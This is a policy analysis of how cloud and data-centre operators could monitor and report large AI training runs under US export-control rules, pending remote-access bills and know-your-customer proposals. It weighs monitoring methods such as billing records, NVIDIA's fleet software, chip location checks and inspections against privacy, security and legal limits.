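An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. At 8 bits, the chip is twice as fast but the numbers are half as long, so the TPP is the same. Using TPP therefore avoids having to choose which precision to assume, which the 2023 order left open.

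About 760 H100s reach the threshold of 12 million TPP. They would fill 95 eight-GPU servers and draw just under 1 MW. The newer GB200 has a TPP of about 40,000, so around 300 GPUs are enough, and they would need less than half a megawatt by Meta's planning figures. The customer with 4,096 H100s would have more than five times the threshold.

A customer at the new US threshold could perform about 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations per second, less than 1% of the speed that triggered US cluster reports in 2023. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take more than four years.

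To apply this threshold, an operator needs to know only which chips the customer can use and how many. An operator that supplies the servers already knows this, so a bare-metal operator can apply the threshold as easily as the operator of a managed service, without measuring anything. A colocation operator would need an inventory of the customer's chips or a good guess. It could tell from its power meter that a customer drawing 50 kW was under the threshold, but a customer drawing 700 kW might be over it with GB200s and under it with H100s.

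#### Who has to apply for the licence?

At first, the duty falls on whoever exports the chips. If a data centre abroad starts serving the listed companies later, BIS requires a licence from "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". Data centres that already provided significant computing power to such companies must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or face restrictions on future exports. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable.

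The owner, the operator and the party making the transfer can be three different companies. Suppose a Malaysian landlord houses a GPU cloud company's servers, and the cloud company rents 1,000 H100s to a Singapore company with a Chinese parent. The cloud company knows how many chips it has rented out and to whom. The landlord may know only that the cloud company draws a few megawatts. If BIS pursued the landlord, it would be targeting the company least able to find the violation, although only the landlord could cut off the building's power.

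The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so a cloud company can't avoid it by dealing with a reseller. BIS requires data centres to investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether people in the listed countries own or control them. In export law, "knowledge" also includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS can infer knowledge if a company deliberately avoids learning the facts, so an operator with strong reasons for suspicion can't protect itself by not asking.

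In this example, power draw, network traffic and processor counters can't show who owns the Singapore company, so the operator would have to consult company registers and ask its customer. A managed training service could have the hyperparameters and loss for every job and still know no more about the customer's parent company than a bare-metal operator does.

#### When do several sites count as one?

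BIS adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to operate as a unified whole by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data. Without this provision, an operator could keep each of its buildings just below 12 million TPP.

A customer could still try to split its work among different companies. If it rented 700 H100s from each of six operators, it would have 4,200 in total, but each operator would supply only about 11 million TPP and would stay below the threshold, provided that operator had no other customers from the listed countries. Training one model across the six sites would require fast connections between them, which might make the sites count as linked. But each operator would see only its own end of a connection, and would need to know what was at the other end to judge whether the sites were linked.

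BIS counts computing by site, whereas Heim and colleagues wanted to regulate the legal entity that provides it, wherever its buildings are. Counting by entity makes it simpler to add up what one cloud company supplies, but counting by site fits training better because the chips in a large run have to work together. Neither method captures a customer that uses several suppliers in turn and moves the saved model between them.

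#### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The exemption depends on what the software does, which most operators can't see.

The operator of a managed training service might be able to tell a recommender from a language model by reading the code or the customer's description of the job. A bare-metal operator would see hundreds of busy GPUs exchanging data, which could mean either. Recommenders are also trained, so even a perfect method of distinguishing training from inference wouldn't settle whether the exemption applied. The operator would probably have to rely on what the customer told it, supported where possible by the customer's line of business.

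Large retailers and social media companies also train language models, so a customer's line of business is only weak evidence of what it is running. A customer could truthfully say that it was renting 2,000 GPUs for its recommender system, then use them for something else at night.

#### Asia and Brazil

The rule also requires exporters to apply for licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter, or whoever passes the chips on, files reports.

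BIS can therefore question many data-centre companies in those countries before their chips arrive. It can ask a Malaysian cloud company who its customers will be, and refuse the licence if the answer is unsatisfactory. The operator most wants to cooperate at this point, but its answers may be out of date a year later, when it has found new tenants.

### What would the Remote Access Security Act add?

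The November rule still depends on the movement of chips. It appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents GPUs in the United States from an operator that bought them there, because those chips have never been exported. Wiley says BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing but not entirely abandoned it.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access itself by requiring licences and imposing penalties, but operators would have no new duties until BIS wrote rules. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It was still pending in late June, when the advocacy group FDD Action published its endorsement, *H.R. 2683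 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators McCormick and Wyden had introduced a separate version in December 2025, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

The House and Senate texts would cover different operators. The Senate version applies to infrastructure as a service as Mell and Grance use the term, which includes virtual machines and bare-metal servers. IAPS points out that a company barred from renting bare metal could train the same model on a managed platform, which the Senate text doesn't cover. IAPS recommends adding platform services and naming those that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model.

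If Congress passed the Senate text unchanged, the law would leave out the operators with the most information. AWS would need to consider the law when it rented out 512 virtual machines, but perhaps not when the same customer sent a SageMaker job that asked for 512 machines and listed the learning rate. Customers who wanted to avoid the law would have a reason to move to a service where the operator could see more of their work. This would weaken the control on access, although the operator would have better evidence if anyone later investigated.

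The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* covers access by a foreign person to a controlled item over a network "from a location other than where the item is physically located". IAPS thinks this appears to include software services, which could let BIS control access to US AI models as well as chips. The Act's literal wording might also cover colocation. A foreign company that owned servers in a Virginia data centre and logged in from abroad would be using controlled chips over a network, even though the building's operator sold it only space and power.

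Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Gottheimer and Moolenaar introduced on 26 June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A company that never looked for misuse, and so had nothing to report, wouldn't break the law.

### How the laws fit the four arrangements

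The table shows where the main duty would fall under each US measure. The entries for the bills and the proposal are readings of their definitions, since no court has had to apply them:

| Measure | Managed training service | Virtual machine or bare metal | Colocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster reports under the 2023 order (revoked) | Operator | Operator | Customer that owns the servers |
| Commerce's 2024 proposal (not final) | Doubtful | Operator | Probably nobody |
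| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Operator | Operator | Customer that runs the cluster |
| Remote Access Security Act, Senate text (pending in June 2026) | Nobody | Operator, once BIS writes rules | Nobody |
| Remote Access Security Act, House text (pending in June 2026) | Operator, once BIS writes rules | Operator, once BIS writes rules | Possibly someone, if the owner logs in from abroad |
| BIS rule of November 2026 (in force) | Exporter, then the overseas operator | Exporter, then the overseas operator | Exporter, then most naturally the customer that rents out its servers |

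Most of these measures impose duties on whoever supplies or possesses computing power. This works reasonably well for finding out how much computing power a customer has, but poorly where the duty also depends on what the customer is doing, because the laws don't impose stricter duties on operators that can see more of their customers' workloads.

It may make sense that the reporting duty in colocation falls on the customer, because a customer that owns 512 servers can report them more accurately than its landlord can. But the government then has to trust the customer. The landlord's delivery records and power readings could be a useful check, though none of the reporting measures requires the landlord to keep them for that purpose.

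### The case for a know-your-customer scheme

Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal is the most developed case for giving operators such duties. It is based on the "know your customer" rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering. Once a customer's use of computing approached a threshold, the operator would identify the company, its directors and the people who ultimately owned or controlled it, and check these details against government registers. The operator would also ask what the customer wanted the computing for, keep records, and report customers who fitted a government-defined high-risk profile.

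Egan and Heim argue that operators could apply the threshold without reading any code or data. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours can be converted into operations. Egan and Heim suggest starting at the amount of computing used to train models such as GPT-4, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10^25 operations, and revising the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

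The total number of operations is less "easily identifiable" than they write, because chip-hours give only a ceiling on compute. For the 4,096-GPU run, the ceiling is about the GPT-4 level, and the likely total is less than half that. The ceiling is good enough for a first filter, because an operator that flags too many customers can ask them questions, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a customer of breaking the law.

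The identity checks could also help with the problem of hidden parent companies in the November rule. Egan and Heim list warning signs including a board with significant ties to a country of concern, unclear sources of funding, and large amounts of data going to or from such a country. They would also have operators watch for changes, such as usage that starts to look like training when the customer said it was running a finished model.

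Banks' experience also suggests that customers might try to avoid being reported. US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split their deposits to stay below that figure, a practice called structuring. A developer could similarly divide a training project into smaller jobs or buy computing from several companies. Egan and Heim proposed that operators share information to catch this, but noted that antitrust law may restrict how much competitors can tell each other.

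Enforcement mattered for the banks too. Regulators did little to enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply and customers became more evasive. Egan and Heim use this history to argue for a government office with the staff to run the scheme. The history also suggests that a purely voluntary system, like the one in the Cloud Security Act, might produce few reports.

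### Where operators and their critics disagree

In comments on Commerce's 2024 proposal, cloud companies and their trade associations objected that infrastructure providers generally can't see what their customers run. They have a commercial interest in saying so, since customers pay for privacy and the companies don't want a new legal duty. But the objection is largely right about code, data and what a model can do, and AWS's Nitro design and Equinix's federal contract give it some support.

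Egan and Heim mostly accept this. They write that an operator can collect a customer's statement about its plans but may find it hard to verify, that training and inference can both need a lot of computing, and that some operators sell "confidential" services designed to keep even the operator from looking at the data. Heim and colleagues accept the same limit for training data and safety tests.

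The objection is much weaker when applied to the size of a job. A cloud company that bills for 4,096 GPUs knows that it supplied them, and Egan and Heim note that customers generally specify the type of cluster and how its GPUs are connected when they order. An order for hundreds of servers on one very fast network is a fair reason to ask whether the customer plans to train a large model. A company that rents out servers may therefore be able to tell which customers might be training something large, even if it can't see what they train.

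The main dispute is over what the operator should do after it notices a large customer. Egan and Heim would have it make enquiries and report customers who fit a defined profile. Under the 2024 proposal, the operator would have had to decide whether it had the "knowledge" that triggered a report, and could have faced penalties for deciding wrongly. A cautious company might therefore have reported every large foreign customer, while another might have avoided learning anything that could count as knowledge.

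A duty to report every customer above a fixed number of chips would remove most of that guesswork, but the government would also receive many reports about harmless work, with the number depending on the threshold. Egan and Heim expected their threshold to capture only a handful of models in 2023. A threshold of 760 H100s would cover far more companies if it applied to everyone, but BIS keeps the number down by looking only at customers with ties to certain countries.

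The two sides also disagree about how much an operator should have to find out. If the law requires only the records that an operator already keeps, a bare-metal company can comply using its billing system. If the company has to confirm that a customer is training a recommender and not a language model, it needs either the customer's cooperation or new measurements, and some customers chose bare metal to avoid such measurements.

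Colocation companies have the strongest case that they can't help, because they don't bill by the chip-hour and may not know which chips are in the room. Egan and Heim left open a wider definition of "compute provider", which could include companies that supply hardware and developers that use their own. The duty for the 4,096-GPU run in colocation would then fall on the company that sold the servers or on the developer. The seller would know the model and number of chips but not when the customer switched them on. The building's operator could tell that from its power meter.

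## Could operators be given a fuller view, and at what cost?

An operator could learn more about a customer's workload in several ways, from asking the customer to letting inspectors into the building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* grades seven monitoring methods by technical readiness. "Currently deployable" methods have working systems or prototypes, "near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research, and those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no prototype. The lowest grade, "speculative", applies to none of the seven. The last column of this table applies the paper's grades to the four arrangements:

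| Monitoring method | Grade | Which operators could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and service records | Currently deployable | All except colocation, which has no chip records |
| Workload classification | Currently deployable with cooperative customers, near-term with evasive ones | All, with much less data in colocation |
| Know-your-customer checks | Near-term | All |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI | All, but colocation depends on it most |
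| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | All |
| Tracking a chip's location | Near-term in software, requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware | All |
| Chip registry | Near-term, though analysts can already use trade data | Mainly colocation |

The paper treats the 2023 executive order as proof that cloud companies can report large training runs in practice. That seems to overstate the evidence, because President Trump revoked the order, apparently before the Commerce Department had finished its reporting rule. The order showed that a government could write a reporting requirement, but it didn't show that operators could comply with one.

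### Checking what customers declare

The least intrusive remedy is to ask customers to declare which chips they are using, how many, for how long, and the size of their largest training run. The operator would then check the answers against its existing records. For the 4,096-GPU run, the operator of a managed service could use its job records, and a company that rents out virtual machines or whole servers could use the bill.

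A colocation operator would gain the most from a customer's declaration, because it could check the declaration against its power meter. A customer that declared 256 H100 servers couldn't easily explain a load of 5.2 MW, since 256 servers draw at most 2.6 MW. The customer could still lie about the type of chip, because a room of GB200s can draw the same power as 4,096 H100s and train models about twice as fast.

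Asking customers to declare what they are training requires only their cooperation and no new equipment, but it is still mostly a proposal. BIS now expects overseas data centres to ask who owns their customers, which is separate from what the customers are training. Egan and Heim's scheme would also have operators add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of the legal threshold.

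Customers could get around those warnings by dividing their work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a RAND analysis of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train. In theory, its developers could have presented the training as 58 separate runs of 10^22 operations. A single operator could add those runs together, but if the runs were split among several operators, the operators would have to share their records to find the total.

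### Requiring a monitoring agent

A law or a rental contract could require customers to keep a monitoring agent in their operating system. This would mainly help operators of virtual machines and bare-metal servers, because operators of managed services already get similar readings. A colocation tenant could also run an agent and send the results to its landlord, but the landlord would then be monitoring equipment its contract may say it doesn't monitor.

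Monitoring software exists, but customers could falsify its readings even if they were required to run it. The operator could prevent much of this by supplying the operating system and setting the hardware to reject any other, but the customer would then lose the control it rented the machine for.

The largest customers would probably refuse to give operators a fuller view. Leading AI labs generally give the operator of a rented cluster only read-only access to their systems, according to *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis on "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. A simple agent might work with read-only access, but an operating system controlled by the operator would not.

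### NVIDIA's fleet software

NVIDIA has its own monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. In December 2025, NVIDIA described it as optional software that customers would install themselves. It is now generally available and free to GPU owners, operators and cloud tenants.

Whoever administers the servers installs an agent and enrols each machine with a token. The agent sends readings from the server, its GPUs, NVLink and the network to NVIDIA's cloud, and the customer views them on a dashboard. The agent can't change the machine's settings, and NVIDIA has published the agent's code so that customers can check what it collects.

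On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would make the service mandatory for neoclouds outside the United States, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). BIS uses the records in its audits. The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, still a small part of the market; CoreWeave alone had more than 250,000 at the end of 2024.

NVIDIA is placing the requirement on the cloud company, but the agent must run in the operating system, which customers normally control on virtual machines and bare-metal servers. The cloud company would have to require the agent in its contracts or keep control of the operating system.

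Fleet Intelligence can also check that a GPU is genuine. The GPU measures its own firmware and configuration and signs the result with a key built into the chip. NVIDIA compares the signed result with the values it expects and returns a pass or a fail, once a day or on request. A pass shows that nobody has tampered with the configuration, but it doesn't show what the GPU has been computing. NVIDIA supports the check only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so the customer with 4,096 H100s, from the older Hopper generation, would get health readings without this signed proof.

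For a colocation operator, the most useful part could be a report that the tenant downloads and hands over. The report would list the tenant's chips, information the operator lacks. The tenant would have to agree to share it, because the readings go to NVIDIA and the tenant's dashboard.

#### Can the software prove where a chip is?

NVIDIA lets users label a machine's "compute zone" when they enrol it, but the label is only the user's declaration. NVIDIA has also developed an optional location check that uses the GPU's confidential-computing functions, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, which relays a Reuters report.

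One way to locate a chip is to time its signed reply to a message from a trusted "landmark" server. Light can travel at most 150 kilometres and back in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres. A slow connection can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. With several landmarks, the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports it.

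*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, more cautiously calls the cost of location checks "feasible but non-trivial". CSET thinks the checks would produce useful leads on smuggling but have serious shortcomings. It recommends that an independent company certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. NVIDIA has such a conflict because it would be reporting the diversion of chips it sells.

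The Chip Security Act, still pending in November 2026, could make location checks compulsory. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a bill that requires security mechanisms on advanced chips before export, possibly including regular check-ins with a server. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called such tracking "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Foster said they never put this in writing.

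Even a perfect location check would not detect the problem that the November 2026 rule addresses. A Malaysian cloud company could prove that its GPUs had never left Kuala Lumpur while a Chinese company's subsidiary used all of them over the internet.

### Signed usage reports from the chip

A chip could count its own operations and sign the total. The customer in the 4,096-GPU run could then give the operator the signed totals, one from each chip, which might add up to, say, 8.4 × 10^24 operations. Without those totals, an operator that leased out the servers could calculate only the upper limit of 2.1 × 10^25.

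The customer couldn't alter a figure without invalidating its signature, so the method could work in all four arrangements, including colocation. The customer could still withhold some reports, so the operator or the regulator would need a reliable list of the customer's chips.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs:

- **Existing counters.** The H100 already counts operations, memory accesses and NVLink traffic. Reusing these counters is cheapest, but they are designed for debugging and accessible through firmware, so a dishonest owner might tamper with them.
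- **A separate processor.** It would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Engineers could protect it more easily, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.
- **Thousands of small circuits.** Each would use up an allowance of computing and disable part of the chip when the allowance ran out. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. This design is closer to an off-switch than a meter.

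None of these is ready for regulators to use. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough chips have the feature. If work began in early 2027, such chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and 2035.

The paper suggests that imperfect security would be enough if it made cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and ensured that a government tampering with its own chips left evidence. A signed total would still combine all the models a customer had trained. Confidential computing, which shields a running program from the operator, might eventually let customers prove further facts, such as that they ran a safety test, without revealing the model.

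### Monitoring the network at the site

Network traffic could help show whether a customer had trained one large model or a hundred small ones. Operators of virtual machines and bare metal already own the switches, so they would mainly need to read the traffic counters more often and keep the readings longer.

In colocation, the customer owns the switches. The operator could divert a little of the light from each fibre that leaves the customer's cage and measure the traffic, but most training traffic stays inside the cage. To see that traffic, the operator would need its own equipment between the customer's servers. The customer would have to agree, and the equipment might fail during a training run. Nobody seems to have tried this for a regulator.

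*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes using the accelerators to verify how a cluster is connected. Regulators could also use the same mechanism to limit how many chips a customer joins together. This would require no extra equipment in the cage, but it is still a proposal and would give regulators much more power than a traffic meter would.

Customers can also train in ways that produce less traffic. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the machines that trained the model INTELLECT-1 synchronised once every 38 minutes. At that rate, a 60-day run would have about 2,270 exchanges, compared with more than a million steps in the 4,096-GPU run. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest models.

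### Sending inspectors

Physical inspection is the most intrusive remedy and one of the most ready for use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates it as currently deployable. An inspector can count the servers, read their serial numbers and compare both with the customer's declaration or a manufacturer's sales records. This would help most in colocation, where the operator would have to let the inspector into the building and the customer would have to open the cage.

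Inspectors could check a random sample of the 512 servers instead of all of them. If one server in ten differed from the declaration, checking 30 would give about a 96% chance of finding at least one that did. But even if the servers matched the declaration, the inspection wouldn't show what they had computed in the past.

NVIDIA already checks some customers' sites after shipment, according to Stanciuc. BIS has extremely limited resources, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out, so it couldn't visit every data centre often. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using location checks to decide where to look more closely. Video tours would be cheaper than visits, but a customer could stage one or generate it with AI.

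### Would more monitoring expose trade secrets?

Usage data can be commercially sensitive even if they include no code. They could show a rival when a company started a large training run, how many GPUs it was using and how fast the training was going. Some operators, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are themselves rivals because they also build AI models.

A monitoring system can reveal a lot about customers, as Nanos and colleagues found when they tested 32 clusters from 25 neoclouds between April and July 2026. One provider gave them a dashboard meant to show only their own machines, but it used a single key that could read every customer's logs and measurements. Those customers included banks, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The researchers could see how busy the GPUs were, project names, the number of requests to some models, and the customers of companies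 that resold the provider's GPUs.

A regulator could ask for much less. It can apply a compute threshold using the number of chips, their type and the hours, without project names or the length of a training step. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension, but a first check on large customers doesn't need perfect verification.

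### Would it create new routes for attackers?

Some of the faults Nanos and colleagues found were in systems that operators use to manage and monitor machines. A bare-metal operator gets much of its information about a server through the BMC network, and some providers had left that network open to other customers. On one cluster, the provider's key gave administrator access to every machine without a password. Wrong network settings on another cluster exposed 532 hostnames and endpoints, some belonging to other customers.

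In the worst case, a series of faults let the researchers run code in another customer account they had set up for the test. That provider later fixed the faults.

SemiAnalysis rates cloud companies and sells research about them, and its report doesn't give an overall failure rate to support the "most" in its title. The objection doesn't depend on that rate, because if a law made every operator collect more data, even a few careless ones could expose many customers.

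Supporters of monitoring reply that the software can be open and limited. NVIDIA's agent, for example, is read-only. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks wouldn't be a backdoor, because the chip's owner would control the software and could see what it did. It also points out that the Chip Security Act expressly doesn't require kill switches. These replies address fears of sabotage better than fears of leaks, since the researchers learned about the other customers just by reading data. Collecting less data and giving each customer a separate key would do more to protect against leaks.

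### What could the US government compel?

The US Constitution probably allows the government to require some of these measures but not others. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu distinguishes objective measurements, such as processing power used and training time, from customer content and subjective judgements. The paper is a law-school note, and no court seems to have ruled on such a scheme.

Under the Fourth Amendment's "third-party doctrine", people generally lose protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. Lu thinks the doctrine may apply to usage measurements but not to encrypted content, because a customer that encrypts its data can reasonably expect privacy. A customer might also consent to monitoring through the operator's terms of service, but only if the terms are clear and specific enough.

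Lu also considers the operator's rights under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak. The government can probably require operators to report routine usage data, but it may not be able to require subjective or burdensome reports. Lu argues that forcing an operator to write a decryption tool would probably count as compelled speech. That argument seems less secure, because a court might treat the tool as a working part of a computer system rather than as speech.

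On this reasoning, a duty to report that a customer used 4,096 GPUs for 60 days would be fairly safe, but a duty to judge whether the customer's model could help hackers would not. A compulsory agent falls somewhere in between, because GPU power and utilisation are objective measurements but the operator would have to obtain them from inside the customer's system.

NVIDIA's requirement for foreign neoclouds is different because the Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not a chip company's terms of sale. A US customer might still argue that NVIDIA was collecting the records on the government's behalf.

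### Would customers move to operators that see less?

Monitoring could drive some foreign customers away from US chips. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report that China's cyber regulator questioned NVIDIA in 2025 over claims that its H20 chips contained location tracking and remote shutdown functions. NVIDIA denies that its GPUs have hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors, but compulsory software for foreign clouds may make some buyers less willing to believe that denial.

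Customers can also move to countries with weaker rules. NVIDIA's requirement applies everywhere except the United States, which limits this option for anyone who wants its chips. A customer that simply dislikes the software could rent from a US company or use another manufacturer's chips.

A duty on managed services and virtual machines could also push customers to bare metal and colocation. The likelihood depends on what the operator has to report. If it reports only chips and hours, and the duty covers both virtual machines and bare metal, customers gain nothing by moving from the first to the second. If the operator has to run an agent or inspect code, a customer that wants secrecy has a good reason to leave.

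Moving to bare metal would be fairly easy for the customer with 512 virtual machines, because its engineers already manage the operating systems. Moving to colocation would be much harder, because the customer would have to buy the servers, find more than 5 MW of power and hire people to maintain the hardware. That makes little sense for a single 60-day run, though a company that trains models all year might find it worthwhile.

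There is some evidence that large customers already choose bare metal for confidentiality. Nanos and colleagues cite the security failures they found as a reason leading labs choose bare-metal clusters. But they name no labs and give no figures in that passage, and they describe labs protecting themselves from careless providers and other customers, not avoiding regulators. Customers may also choose bare metal to get the newest chips, such as the GB300s that Google rents out only in that form.

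The evidence for colocation is even weaker. Equinix's ban on photography suggests that some of its customers value privacy, but it doesn't show that they chose colocation for that reason.

If leading labs already prefer bare metal, a duty limited to managed services and virtual machines wouldn't drive many of them away, because it wouldn't cover them. It would mostly affect smaller customers, whose jobs are less likely to reach a threshold.

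Displacement seems to have happened under export controls, when Chinese companies reportedly turned to renting chips on a large scale. BIS says the November rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries. The Chinese companies had a stronger motive to get around the rules than a customer facing a reporting duty would have, because they couldn't legally buy the chips.

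A law could reduce the incentive to move by placing the same duty on whoever controls the accelerators, which in colocation would usually be the tenant. A customer that moved there would still have to report its chips, but the government would need the landlord's records or an inspection to check the report, instead of a cloud company's bills.
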